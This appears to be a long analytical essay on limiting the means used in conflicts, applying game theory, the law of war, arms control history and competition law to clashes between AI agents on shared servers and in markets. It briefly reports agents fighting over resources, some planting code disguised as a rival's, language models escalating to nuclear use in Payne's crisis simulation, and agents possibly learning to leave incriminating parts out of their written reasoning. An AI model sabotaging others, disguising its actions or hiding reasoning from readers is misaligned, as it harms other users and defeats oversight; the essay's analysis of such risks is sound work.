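The earlier findings on difficulty also hold for resources. Choosing which whole resources to remove is NP-complete, while gradual removal can reach any outcome that beats the players' security levels, now with any number of players. Deng and Conitzer assume that everybody sees what the others have given up and that nobody can rearm. They leave cases where these assumptions fail to later research, but such cases matter for software because an agent that has handed back a password may have kept a copy.

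### Improvements that need no forecast

A disarmament game always has another equilibrium, in which nobody gives up anything. Deng and Conitzer think it reasonable to expect players to find the better ones. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) look for changes that help without predicting which equilibrium players will find.

An outcome is a *Pareto improvement* on another if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to a game that guarantees a Pareto improvement however the players would have played. Proving that a change is safe requires two assumptions about behaviour. The first is that players never use a strictly dominated action, so anyone studying the game can cross out such actions, then any that become dominated as a result. The second is that players treat two games alike if the games differ only in the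 names of the actions and the scale of the payoffs.

Under these assumptions, giving up actions is a safe Pareto improvement in just two cases, both judged after removing dominated actions from the old and new games. In the first, every outcome left in the new game is at least as good for everyone as every outcome left in the old one, and strictly better than at least one of them. In the second, the new game has the same structure as the old one, with payoffs that are never lower and sometimes higher. Removing defection from the prisoner's dilemma is an example of the first case. The only outcome left in the old game is mutual defection, which gives each player 1, while the only outcome left in the new game gives each player 3.

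Simple cases like this are quick to check. In general, checking whether a particular set of promises qualifies is as hard as telling whether two networks are identical apart from their labels. Experts think the difficulty of that problem lies between easy and NP-complete. Deciding whether any qualifying set exists is NP-complete.

Many sensible limits fail the test because they take a possible victory away from somebody. Sauerberg and Oesterheld describe two countries that dispute a seaway newly opened by melting ice. Each can announce a claim or enforce it with its navy, and each can claim either the disputed part or the whole seaway, including the other's waters. International outrage makes claiming the whole seaway a dominated action, so only claims to the disputed part remain once dominated actions are removed.

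| | B announces | B sends its navy |
|---|---|---|
| **A announces** | 2, 2 | 0, 5 |
| **A sends its navy** | 5, 0 | −10, −10 |

The obvious limit is a ban on navies. It would give each country a payoff of 2 and rule out the disaster in the bottom corner, but a country that expected to win 5 would be worse off and might refuse to sign.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose a *token game* instead. Each country secretly writes "announce" or "navy" on a piece of paper, and both reveal their papers together. The countries have promised in advance to carry out a plan for each combination, and some plans use a public lottery. For example, if one writes "navy" and the other writes "announce", both claim the whole seaway and a lottery decides which one sends ships. The country that sends ships gets 8 and the other gets −1. The country that wrote "navy" has a two in three chance of being the one to send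 ships, so it gets 5 on average and the other gets 2.

The plans turn every old payoff *v* into 0.6*v* + 2. The winner still gets 5, the loser gets 2 instead of 0, and two announcements give each country 3.2 instead of 2. Because this only rescales the payoffs, the countries should write down whatever they would have done for real, and neither can end up worse off. (Sauerberg and Oesterheld print −5.5 for two "navy" papers, but their formula gives −4, which the countries can produce by tossing a fair coin between a real clash and two announcements.) Some Mythos 5 agents also replaced a fight over the backend with a performance contest, but nothing guaranteed that the users whose agents lost would be no worse off.

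The token game keeps a real chance of war and would not work without it. If nothing bad happened when both countries wrote "navy", both would write it.

The seaway table shows how strong this effect can be. Let *q* be the chance that the other country sends its navy. Announcing is then worth 2(1 − *q*), and sending the navy is worth 5(1 − *q*) − 10*q*. The two are equal when *q* is 3/13, or about 23%. If each country sends its navy that often, neither can do better by changing, and they clash about 5% of the time. Suppose a treaty on weapons reduces the loss from a clash from 10 to 1. The two options are then equal when *q* is 75%, so clashes happen 56% of the time, and each country's average payoff falls from about 1.5 to 0.5. The game also has two equilibria in which one side always yields and nobody clashes, so the treaty need not do harm. But where neither side reliably yields, making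 clashes less harmful can leave both worse off.

### A cap that raises spending

Limits can also backfire by making a contest more even. Che and Gale (1998), in *Caps on Political Lobbying*, study two lobbyists who want the same favour from a politician. The bigger spender wins and neither gets its money back, an arrangement economists call an *all-pay auction*. Two agents that use up computing time to keep each other off a machine are in much the same position.

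Suppose the prize is worth 100 to the stronger side and 40 to the weaker. The weaker side will never spend more than 40, so the stronger side never needs to either. Neither can settle on a fixed amount, because the other would either spend slightly more or give up, so in equilibrium both choose at random. The stronger side picks an amount between 0 and 40, with every amount equally likely. The weaker side spends nothing 60% of the time and otherwise picks in the same way.

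If the weaker side spends *b*, it wins with probability *b*/40. This is worth *b* on average, so it breaks even whatever it spends. If the stronger side spends *b*, it wins with probability 0.6 + *b*/100. This is worth 60 + *b* on average, so it nets 60 whatever it spends. Neither side can therefore gain by changing how much it spends. The stronger side spends 20 on average and the weaker side 8, for a total of 28, and the weaker side wins 20% of the time.

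If spending is now capped at 19, both sides spend exactly 19. They tie, so each wins half the time, which is worth 50 − 19 = 31 to the stronger side and 20 − 19 = 1 to the weaker. A side that spent less would certainly lose, and the cap rules out spending more. Total spending therefore rises from 28 to 38.

| Cap on each side | Expected total spending | Weaker side's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
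| None | 28 | 20% |
| 30 | 28 | 20% |
| 19 | 38 | 50% |
| 14 | 28 | 50% |
| 5 | 10 | 50% |

Without a cap, the stronger side's ability to outspend its rival discourages the rival from trying. A cap just under 20 removes that ability but still allows both sides to spend heavily. With these values, caps between 14 and 20 raise total spending and caps below 14 reduce it. If the spending is pure waste, the cap of 19 cuts the two sides' combined gain from 60 to 32, partly because the side that values the prize less now wins it more often.

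The result depends on a cap that nobody can exceed, so a hard limit can backfire where a sanction would do no harm. In a comment also titled *Caps on Political Lobbying*, Kaplan and Wettstein let lobbyists exceed the cap at an extra cost, such as a fine or a less efficient way of spending. The stronger side can then still outspend the weaker, and each side's chance of winning stays the same. Total costs also remain at 28, but some of that money now goes to fines and workarounds instead of the contest itself.

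Che and Gale (2006) replied that a soft cap can also make the contest more even when one side has lower costs than the other. If the stronger lobbyist is a particularly good fundraiser, a cap on money takes away its main advantage and affects the weaker one less. Competition then intensifies, and total costs rise again. The same could happen with a limit on means. Banning the one technique at which a dominant agent excels might encourage weaker agents that had previously avoided it to challenge it.

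Other changes to the model favour caps. In *Politician Preferences and Caps on Political Lobbying*, Pastine and Pastine let the politician prefer one lobbyist's position, and find that once a cap begins to bind, tightening it always reduces expected spending. A server owner who thinks one job matters more than another is like this politician. *The Effectiveness of Caps on Political Lobbying* finds that a lower cap may raise spending in a particular contest, but always lowers the total a rule-maker would expect before knowing what the prize is worth to each side. This is reassuring, because whoever sets limits for a server normally has to do so before knowing what the agents will quarrel over.

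*Political Contribution Caps and Lobby Formation* provides some empirical evidence from US states that limited how much political action committees (groups that collect and pass on campaign money) could give. Very strict caps reduced the number of committees, while looser ones increased it. This fits the general pattern that moderate limits are riskier than strict ones, although the mechanism differs from Che and Gale's. Here the cap improves a lobby's bargaining position with the politician, so more people find a lobby worth forming.

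### When fighting gets cheaper for one side

The capped auction assumes that the two sides fight, but whether they do depends on bargaining. In the earlier example of two agents bargaining over machine time, one agent's strength was hidden. Fearon also has a model in which both sides agree about who would probably win, but the side making the demand does not know how much the other minds the losses from fighting.

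A numerical example shows how a limit on means changes that risk. Agents A and B dispute 100 hours of machine time, and each would win a fight half the time. A fight costs A the equivalent of *a* hours. B's cost, which only B knows, is equally likely to be any value between 0 and *C* hours. A makes a single demand for 50 + *d* hours, and B either accepts or fights.

B gets 50 − *d* hours if it accepts and, on average, 50 minus its cost if it fights, so it fights when its cost is below *d*. The chance of that is *d*/*C*. A therefore gains *d* with probability 1 − *d*/*C* and loses *a* with probability *d*/*C*. Its average gain is

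*d*(1 − *d*/*C*) − *a*(*d*/*C*).

This is largest when *d* = (*C* − *a*)/2. Dividing by *C* gives the chance of a fight:

(1 − *a*/*C*)/2.

If *a* is at least as large as *C*, A demands nothing extra and there is no fight. Otherwise A faces what Powell (2006) calls a risk-return trade-off.

The table shows what happens when a rule changes how much harm a fight does. The last column is the chance of a fight multiplied by its combined harm to A and B. B's harm is averaged over the cases where B chooses to fight.

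| Cost to A (*a*) | B's highest possible cost (*C*) | A's extra demand (*d*) | Chance of a fight | Average combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 5 | 25% | 3.1 |
| 2 | 20 | 9 | 45% | 2.9 |
| 5 | 10 | 2.5 | 25% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 12 | 1 | 8% | 0.9 |

In the second row, a rule greatly reduces the harm a fight does to A, but not to B. A asks for more, fights become nearly twice as common, and the rule's benefit almost disappears. A smaller reduction in the harm to A, from 10 to about 7, would slightly raise the average loss, to 3.3. Halving the harm to both sides, as in the third row, leaves the chance of a fight at 25% and halves the average loss. In the fourth row, the rule protects only B, and fights become rare because A knows that B now has less to fear from one.

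How often the agents fight depends only on how much a fight harms one side relative to the other. A limit therefore won't make fights more frequent if it reduces the harm to both sides in the same proportion, or if it mainly protects the side that responds to demands. It risks making them more frequent if it mainly protects the side that makes demands, as a ban on retaliation would.

The model is a strong simplification. A makes one offer, B cannot make a counteroffer, both care only about average outcomes, and B's costs are spread evenly to keep the algebra short. Researchers have also disagreed about the basic effect. Gartzke, Li and Boehmer used game theory to reject the idea that states which trade with each other fight less because war would end that trade. Polachek and Xiang (2010) concluded in *How Opportunity Costs Decrease the Probability of War* that higher opportunity costs, such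 as lost trade, do make war less likely when states are uncertain about each other, and they consider this consistent with the data on trade and conflict. If they are right, reducing what each side loses by fighting should generally make fights more frequent.

The formula does not include harm to bystanders. As long as neither agent takes that harm into account, a rule that protects only bystanders does not change the chance of a fight, so all the harm it prevents is a gain. If a rule also reduces what A loses by fighting, and this raises the share of disputes that lead to fights from 25% to 45%, the rule must cut the harm to bystanders per fight by more than 44% before they are better off.

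### Nuclear stability and humane war

Strategists faced the same problem in the early years of the hydrogen bomb. If neither superpower dares to start a nuclear war, each may feel freer to start smaller ones. In Arms Control Wonk's *The Stability-Instability Paradox* (2010), Michael Krepon traces this idea to the military writer B.H. Liddell Hart, who suggested in 1954 that the H-bomb made full-scale war less likely but limited war more likely. The political scientist Glenn Snyder gave the paradox its standard form in a 1965 essay, but Krepon notes that Snyder added that "one could argue precisely the opposite."

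Analysts have read the history in two ways. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly but backed opposing sides in Korea, Vietnam, Angola and Afghanistan. India and Pakistan declared themselves nuclear powers in 1998 and fought in the Kargil district of Kashmir the next year. More optimistic analysts, including Kenneth Waltz, reply that Kargil and later crises did not grow into full-scale war. A 2009 statistical study in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, summarised in *Stability–instability paradox* (2021), found that nuclear weapons were associated with fewer large wars and more small conflicts, as the paradox predicts. It also found that war was more likely when only one of two opponents had them.

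Mutual fear, rather than a rule, kept nuclear weapons out of these wars, but a rule against the worst means could work similarly by removing the danger of escalation. Suppose agent A loses 2 hours in a quarrel, with a 10% chance that the quarrel escalates and A loses 80 more. A's expected loss is 10 hours. If a hard limit makes escalation impossible, that falls to 2 hours, and the risk of a fight rises from 25% to 45% unless B's expected loss falls too. Even so, many small fights may be preferable to a few that could destroy something irreplaceable. The paradox is therefore only a weak argument against banning the worst means, though it is a better argument for ensuring that agents still lose something in minor fights.

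The historian Samuel Moyn makes a different objection in *Humane* (2021). He argues that after 2001 the United States made its wars less brutal through closer legal control, a retreat from torture and more precise strikes. He says this helped the wars continue indefinitely, because a public that saw less cruelty had less reason to demand peace. He takes the worry from Tolstoy, who feared that making war more humane would make it easier to accept. Moyn objects that efforts to make war more humane replaced efforts to end it, though he does not want war to be crueller.

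One reply is that brutality has a poor record of ending wars. American forces fought in Vietnam for years with far less restraint, amid much public opposition. The wars after 2001 lasted long for other reasons too, such as the absence of conscription and low American casualties, and it is difficult to tell how much the rules of conduct prolonged them. Restraint also protects actual people, and it is only a guess that a war would have been shorter without it.

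Moyn's argument still exposes a weakness in the claim that protecting bystanders has no downside. The claim holds only if bystanders' suffering puts no pressure on those who decide whether to fight. A principal who has to answer complaints from other users feels some of that pressure and might call off their agent. If limits prevent clashes from harming bystanders, the principals may never learn that they have given their agents contradictory orders. An operator can counter this by reporting every clash to the principals, even if it did no damage. It can also penalize fights. In the example above, taking 8 hours from A whenever its demand leads to a fight would bring the risk back down to 25%, and those hours could go to other users.

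## Limits on weapons and targets in war

The law of war limits the means people may use in their most destructive conflicts, without deciding which side is right. Lawyers separate whether a state may go to war from how it may fight. The same rules therefore apply to soldiers in an invading army and soldiers resisting the invasion, and both may shoot enemy soldiers but not prisoners. Almost every government at war believes its cause is just, so if the rules bound only the side in the wrong, neither side would think they applied to it.

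The Hague Regulations of 1907 state the basic principle: "The right of belligerents to adopt means of injuring the enemy is not unlimited." Later treaties make it more specific. *Distinction* requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objectives, not civilians. *Proportionality* allows attacks on military targets that may kill civilians, but not if the expected harm to them would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The ban on *unnecessary suffering* also protects soldiers. In 1868, for example, a group of states gave up explosive projectiles lighter than 400 grams, because an ordinary bullet puts a soldier out of action and an exploding one only makes the wound worse. Other treaties ban entire types of weapon, including poison gas, biological weapons and blinding lasers.

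These rules differ in how much they ask of the person who has to obey them.

| Rule | What a soldier must know or judge |
|---|---|
| Do not use poison gas | What the shell contains |
| Do not kill someone who has surrendered | Whether the person has surrendered |
| Attack only military objectives | What the enemy uses a building for |
| Do not cause unnecessary suffering | Whether a milder weapon would achieve as much |
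| Do not cause excessive civilian harm | How many civilians may die, and how much the attack is worth |

The ban on poison gas prohibits a specific act, so a soldier can obey it by checking a weapon's label. The proportionality rule requires a commander to weigh civilian lives against military advantage. Because these have no common unit and the attack's outcome is not yet known, two honest commanders can reach opposite answers. An AI agent under a rule against "excessive" harm to other users' work would have the same difficulty, and it would also be a party to the conflict it was judging.

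But the exact rules cover only a small part of the harm. Gas killed about 90,000 soldiers in the First World War, roughly 1% of the military dead. Artillery killed far more, and no treaty banned it. Only the rules that call for judgement limit what an army may do with ordinary shells and bombs. This counts against the second premise, that most of the serious harm comes from means people can describe in advance.

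### Gas, submarines and bombers

Britain and Germany entered the Second World War under some form of limit on poison gas, submarine attacks on merchant ships, and the bombing of cities, but only the limit on gas lasted.

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas in war, though many states reserved the right to use it against anyone who used it first. In the Second World War, Germany and the Allies both built up stocks, and Germany developed nerve agents that the Allies did not have. Neither side used gas against the other in battle, even when Germany faced total defeat. But states did use gas against people who could not retaliate with it. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, Japan used gas in China, and Germany murdered enormous numbers of Jews and other prisoners with gas in its death camps.

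A 1936 protocol, which Germany had joined, required submarines to get a merchant ship's crew and passengers to safety before sinking it, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted. On the day Britain declared war on Germany in 1939, a German submarine sank the liner *Athenia* without warning, killing more than 100 people. The submarine's captain had apparently mistaken the liner for an armed ship. Hitler then tightened the orders on passenger ships, but his navy pressed for looser ones and gradually got them. Within a year, German submarines were sinking ships around Britain on sight.

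No treaty dealt specifically with bombing from the air. In September 1939 President Roosevelt asked both sides to spare civilians, and each agreed on condition that the other did the same. Germany bombed Warsaw that month, but Britain and Germany mostly avoided each other's cities until the summer of 1940. In August, German bombers hit central London, probably by mistake. Churchill sent bombers to Berlin the next night, and the German campaign against London began two weeks later.

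In *Cooperation under Fire*, Legro (1995) used archives from Germany, Britain, the United States and the former Soviet Union to explain these different outcomes. He attributes them to the cultures of the armed services, meaning their beliefs and customs about how to wage war. Germany's submarine commanders had prepared to attack trade, and Britain's bomber force existed to strike the enemy's homeland. Gas had no such support, and both armies regarded it as a nuisance that slowed their own troops.

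Legro compares this explanation with two others, the balance of power and international norms. If the balance of power decided whether states kept to a limit, they would drop it when they expected to gain by doing so. But Germany sank ships on sight even though it had only 57 submarines in 1939 and risked bringing the United States into the war. If international norms decided it, the clearest rule should have lasted longest, yet the submarine rule was the most exact of the three and broke down within a year.

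Culture also helps explain why some accidents led to escalation. An armed service will treat an incident as a reason to start fighting in a certain way only if it already wants to fight that way. In December 1943, German aircraft bombed the Italian port of Bari and hit an American ship loaded with mustard gas. The gas injured more than 600 people, and Allied doctors at first did not know where it had come from. The incident did not lead to a gas war, and when Churchill asked his military chiefs in 1944 to consider using gas, they advised against it.

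Three kinds of weapon in one war are a small sample, and culture is hard to separate from circumstances. For example, a navy too weak to fight a fleet battle has good reason to favor submarines, whatever its culture. One review of Legro's book in the *American Political Science Review* pointed out that the origin of these military preferences remains an open problem. Fear of retaliation must also have helped limit the use of gas, since German leaders suspected that the Allies had nerve agents too. But the threat of retaliation did not stop Britain and Germany from bombing each other's cities.

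### Why "no gas" is easier to keep than "some gas"

The economist Thomas Schelling's explanation in *Arms and Influence* (1966) depends less on what generals like. Enemies can rarely negotiate detailed limits during a war, so each has to guess which limits the other will recognise, and they tend to settle on lines that stand out to both. "No gas" is such a line, whereas "some gas" leaves open how much, where, against whom, and who decides whether an attack stayed within the limit. The two sides might have accepted gas only against soldiers, or only in defence, but neither could have expected the other to choose the same compromise.

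A limit on weapons or targets does not have to depend on the amount of damage. A small nuclear shell might do less harm than a large raid with ordinary bombs, but everyone can see that it is nuclear. In the Korean War, the United States used no nuclear weapons, and its bombers generally stayed south of the Yalu River, the border with China. A river makes a good limit because both sides can find it on a map. Both sides also have a reason not to cross a conspicuous limit even slightly, since they may find no other obvious place to stop.

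The submarine and bombing rules lacked this quality. Merchant ships carried guns, sailed under naval escort and reported submarines by radio, and Germany could cite each practice to argue that the rule no longer applied. A bomber crew could aim at a dockyard and still hit houses, so people on the ground could not tell whether the enemy had broken the rule or missed. A British study in 1941 found that only about a third of the crews who reported attacking their target had come within five miles of it.

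Schelling and Legro can both explain the restraint on gas, so that case does not favor either account. Legro better explains why armed services reacted so differently to accidents, while Schelling better explains why no looser limit took hold once the first one had failed. But a conspicuous limit did not protect Ethiopia, which had no gas of its own and no ally willing to retaliate for it.

### What the statistics show

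Morrow (2007), in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, tested explanations of restraint using data on the interstate wars of the twentieth century. Each entry records how one state treated one opponent on one issue in one war, so Germany's treatment of British prisoners and Britain's treatment of German prisoners are separate entries. The nine issues include prisoners, civilians, aerial bombing, conduct at sea, and chemical and biological weapons. Coders assessed how serious and frequent the violations were, whether they were state policy or the work of individuals, how clearly they broke the law, and how good the evidence was. These assessments were combined into a single measure of compliance, which Morrow compared with the opponent's compliance and with each side's record of ratifying treaties.

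States tended to behave as their opponents did, especially when both had ratified the relevant treaty. Morrow argues that a treaty helps by making clear what counts as a violation, so each side knows what to respond to and what to expect in return. Democracies were more likely to comply with a treaty if they had ratified it, but ratification made no difference to how other states behaved.

Compliance also depended on how easily individuals could break a rule by themselves. A soldier can shoot a prisoner alone, but a gas attack needs special shells, trained crews and an order from above. Compliance was among the best for the rules on chemical and biological weapons and among the worst for those on the treatment of civilians. Morrow's later book, *Order within anarchy*, adds that violations tend to come early in a war. This is a reason to set limits before a conflict starts rather than wait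 for the parties to develop them.

None of this proves that treaties cause restraint. Governments that already intend to behave well may be more likely to ratify, and a brutal war can make both sides behave badly without either copying the other. More than half of the 5.7 million Soviet prisoners held by Germany died, compared with about 4% of British and American prisoners. The Soviet Union had not ratified the 1929 convention on prisoners, which fits Morrow's pattern. But German leaders also regarded Slavs as inferior and planned for mass death in the east, and Soviet ratification would hardly have changed that.

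Other states can also enforce the rules. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* finds that states at war may spare civilians because they expect outsiders, especially democracies, to coerce them otherwise. This helps a victim too weak to retaliate, but only if an outsider is willing and able to act.

### When inspection reveals too much

A state usually notices when its enemy uses gas against it, but it may not notice when the enemy builds more missiles, so a limit on what states may own needs inspection. An arms race resembles war in Fearon's bargaining model, because both sides could agree to the same balance of forces and spend less. But to trust the agreement, each must see enough of the other's forces to detect cheating, and the same information may show it where to strike. Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this problem is the main reason states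 so seldom agree to arms control.

Suppose inspectors would have to visit 60% of a country's bases to catch violations reliably, but an enemy that had seen more than 40% could plan a successful surprise attack. No level of inspection would then satisfy both sides, however much they wanted a deal. If better instruments let inspectors catch violations reliably by visiting only 30% of the bases, an agreement would become possible.

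In Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, one of Coe and Vaynman's cases, inspectors who could find hidden weapons could also learn how to find Saddam Hussein, and American intelligence used the UN inspections to eavesdrop on the forces that protected him. A government in that position has reason to obstruct inspectors whether or not it is hiding weapons. Some arms treaties overcame this problem, though a few mainly shifted the arms race to weapons they didn't cover.

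Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, examine when technology with civilian uses makes arms control harder. Inspectors have to look more closely when the military version resembles the civilian one, and a close look reveals more than they need to know when the technology is used throughout the economy and the armed forces. AI agents have both properties. An agent can sabotage a server with the same tools it uses to maintain it, and a rival that checked the agent's memory for stolen passwords could also read the principal's business plans.

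### Landmines and autonomous weapons

The treaty banning anti-personnel landmines sets a very clear limit. Its members promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make, keep or transfer them. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), 94 countries have destroyed a total of more than 55 million mines, and the number of states with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but for years even the major holdouts largely avoided using the mines.

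Then five members that feel threatened by Russia left the Mine Ban Treaty. The withdrawals of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania took effect on 27 December 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February 2026. As Abramson (2026) reports in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, all five cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and Finland, Lithuania and Poland planned to produce mines again. Ukraine cannot leave while it is at war, so it announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty. The other members replied that the treaty does not allow suspension. The United States has also dropped its geographic restrictions on using mines.

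This fits Morrow's finding that limits work better when both sides accept them. Russia had used mines extensively in Ukraine, and its neighbours were no longer willing to do without a weapon their likely enemy had. They objected to being the only side bound by the rule, and the rule's clarity did not resolve that objection. A commentary on ReliefWeb argues that the departures have more to do with showing resolve than with defence, and that the mines may harm the countries' own citizens more than an invader. Even so, all five gave six months' notice, which gave other states a warning that a secret violation would not have.

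Mines and other explosives left over from war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest figure since 2020. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) attributes the toll partly to new use and production. The five countries' withdrawals from the Mine Ban Treaty can't have contributed much, since the first took effect four days before the end of the year. The treaty still has 162 members.

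Talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, have not produced any limits. When the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva in November 2026, a clear majority wanted to negotiate a binding agreement by 2028, but any member can block a decision because the convention works by consensus. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that at about two in the morning on the last night, delegates were still considering a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, both phrases had been removed because Russia objected. The final text commits states only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and whether that instrument will be binding is still unsettled.

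Landmine campaigners met the same obstacle in the 1990s and wrote their treaty outside the consensus system with willing states. Løvold thinks supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons must now do the same. They would get stronger rules, but Russia and the United States probably wouldn't join, which would recreate the situation that led five countries to leave the landmine ban. Autonomous weapons also lack an obvious line of the kind Schelling described. A drone that waits for a person's approval can look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update can turn one into the other.

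### Language models in nuclear crises

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and many scholars credit a taboo as well as fear of retaliation. Language models have learned from a great deal of writing about that taboo. If they had absorbed it, developers could hope that agents would keep to some limits without anyone imposing them. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) provides some evidence on whether models have absorbed the taboo by having them play the leaders of two nuclear powers in a crisis.

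The players were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games, and each model also played a copy of itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They had 30 options, from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's cities. To represent accidents, the simulation sometimes replaced a nuclear-level choice with a more extreme one, and only the side that had made the choice learned of the replacement.

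By Payne's count, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. This probably overstates actual use a little, because the count covers every option from a limited nuclear strike upwards, including two that are threats. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Nuclear use made the opponent back down in only 18% of cases according to the paper's main text, or 14% according to an appendix.

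Payne concludes that the models do recognise a limit, but place it at total destruction rather than at the first use of a nuclear weapon. Claude threatened to destroy cities in 64% of its games but never did so. GPT-5.2 kept its strikes to military targets and said it was avoiding population centres. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases an accident raised GPT-5.2's chosen action to the maximum level.

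That limit also shifted when games had a deadline. Without one, GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17% of games and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it reached that level in every game and won 75% of them. A developer who tested it only without deadlines would have greatly overestimated its restraint.

The game's design makes these results look worse than they should. Territory went to whichever side escalated further, so a side that made a concession could only lose ground. Threats against cities counted in full only after somebody had used a nuclear weapon, which gave both sides a reason to use one first. Players were told in one scenario that "Success requires decisive nuclear action", and in another to consider every option despite the taboo. No real population was at risk, and Payne had no human players for comparison, though an earlier study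 he cites found language models more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The percentages are not a forecast, since they come from only 21 games and the models' developers have since replaced them. They do show that reading about a taboo was not enough to make these models keep it when the rules rewarded breaking it.

### What carries over to AI agents

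A server owner can follow the law of war by applying the same limits to both sides of a conflict, whichever side is in the right. Schelling's argument for simple, clear limits applies most directly to agents from different developers, which may have no trusted way to negotiate. Both sides would understand "never touch another user's process" the same way, but each could easily interpret "interfere no more than necessary" in its own favour.

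Accidents are at least as dangerous for agents as for armies. A setup fault started the fight among the Mythos 5 agents working on mathematics. States had weeks or months between the first incidents at sea or in the air and unrestricted attacks, but agents can escalate within minutes, so a person may not have time to explain the mistake.

When two agents run on the same server, its owner can inspect both and tell each only whether the other has complied. The great powers have no authority above them that could do this. Such inspection avoids Coe and Vaynman's problem as long as both principals trust the owner. The problem returns when the agents run on machines belonging to rival companies.

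The threat of retaliation is harder to reproduce among AI agents. The two sides refrained from using gas partly because each could retaliate and would know who had attacked. Some of the agents in Anthropic's experiment planted code disguised as a rival's, so a victim could easily retaliate against the wrong agent. An operator who gave agents the means to retaliate would also give them tools for sabotage.

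The generals Legro studied brought decades of training and tradition to the decision whether to use gas, and political leaders could do little to change their habits during a war. Developers have far more control over an AI agent's habits. They can train the agent to treat a limit as fixed, then test whether it still keeps to the limit when it faces a deadline and is about to lose.

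## Limits on competitive conduct in markets

The law lets businesses seriously harm each other by competing. A bakery that sells better bread for less may put the bakery next door out of business without owing it anything. But it may not set fire to the other bakery, lie about its flour or threaten its customers. Many AI agents will come into this kind of conflict, since people already use them to buy, sell and trade.

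English judges stated the principle in a case about the tea trade. In 1885 a group of shipowners sent ships to Hankow in China to underbid the Mogul Steamship Company, and offered rebates to merchants who shipped only with the group. Mogul had to carry tea at a loss. It sued and lost in every court, finally in the House of Lords in 1891. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Bowen had listed what a trader may not do to a rival, including fraud, intimidation, obstruction and inducing others to break their contracts, but he did not list cutting prices to drive a rival away.

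Bowen's list in effect limited the means competitors could use. Modern competition law would probably condemn the shipowners anyway, for fixing terms with each other and perhaps for pricing so low. Lawmakers have extended the list since then because some harmful conduct looks just like ordinary trade.

### Acts, effects and intentions

Spoofing means placing orders on an exchange while intending to cancel them before anyone can accept them. Suppose silver trades at $30.00 and a trader wants to buy it for less. The trader places a small, genuine order to buy at $29.98 and several large orders to sell just above the market price. Other traders, many of them programs, take the large orders as a sign that the price will fall, and lower their own offers. Somebody sells to the spoofer at $29.98, who then cancels the large orders. Michael Coscia used a program that did this in a fraction of a second.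 He made about $1.4 million in under three months in 2011, and in 2015 became the first person convicted of spoofing in the United States.

The ban targets a specific act, but honest traders also cancel most of their orders, so the offence also requires an intention to cancel. Coscia's programmer testified that Coscia asked for a program that would avoid completing the large orders. About a third of his small orders on one exchange led to a trade, compared with well under 1% of his large ones.

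Predatory pricing is harder to define, because low prices are usually a goal of competition law. Suppose a vendor buys water at $1.50 a bottle and sells it at $1.20 to drive out the vendor next door. If it sells 1,000 bottles a month, it loses $300 a month, or $1,800 by the time its rival gives up after six months. If it can then sell as many bottles at $2.10, it recovers the loss in three months. If a new vendor arrives as soon as the price goes up, the first vendor can't recover its loss this way, and customers have benefited from six months of lower prices.

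American courts judge predation largely by its likely effect. In *Brooke Group* (1993), the cigarette maker Liggett accused Brown & Williamson of selling generic cigarettes below cost to punish Liggett for its low prices. The Supreme Court ruled that a plaintiff must show both a price below cost and a realistic prospect of recovering the loss later. Liggett could not show the second, and the Court held that even proof of pure malice towards a rival would not be a substitute.

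European courts give intention more weight. The chemical company AKZO threatened to cut its prices for flour additives unless a small British rival, ECS, stopped selling to AKZO's customers in the plastics industry. In 1991 the European Court of Justice ruled that when a dominant firm's price covers the extra cost of making each unit but not its full costs, the price is unlawful if it is part of a plan to eliminate a competitor, but can otherwise be lawful.

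These tests would work differently for AI agents. Software can check an act before an agent carries it out, but whether a low price is predatory under American law depends on later events, such as whether a new vendor enters the market. Intention may be easier to establish for agents than for people, since many agents write out their reasoning before they act. But that record can be incomplete or misleading, and an agent that expects someone to read it may learn to leave out the incriminating parts.

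### When peace is the offence

Competition law also bans rivals from ending their conflict peacefully by agreeing not to undercut each other. In the United States, the people responsible for such an agreement can go to prison for up to ten years. The ban protects customers, who pay more when sellers stop competing.

Conflict between selling agents benefits bystanders as long as the sellers compete by making better offers, whereas a fight between agents on a shared server can damage other users' work, so a truce there usually helps bystanders. An agent trained to seek a truce in every conflict would be well suited to joining a cartel. Limits on selling agents therefore have to cover not only fraud and sabotage but also some forms of cooperation, such as discussing prices with rivals or dividing up customers.

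### Safeguards in trading systems

Financial exchanges have the most developed limits on machines that compete with each other, and they apply them at several points.

Before an order reaches an exchange, the broker's computer compares it with limits on price, size and the customer's credit. If a trader types 10 million shares instead of 10,000, the computer rejects the order. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has required these checks since 2011.

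In 2012, weak checks cost Knight Capital, a large American broker, more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. In late July, a technician copied new software to only seven of the firm's eight servers. When Knight began trading with the new software on 1 August, the eighth server ran an old function that kept sending orders after it had bought or sold enough. Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving its system with those its customers had placed. While looking for the fault, staff removed the new code from the seven working servers, which made those malfunction too. Knight made 4 million unintended trades during the 45 minutes.

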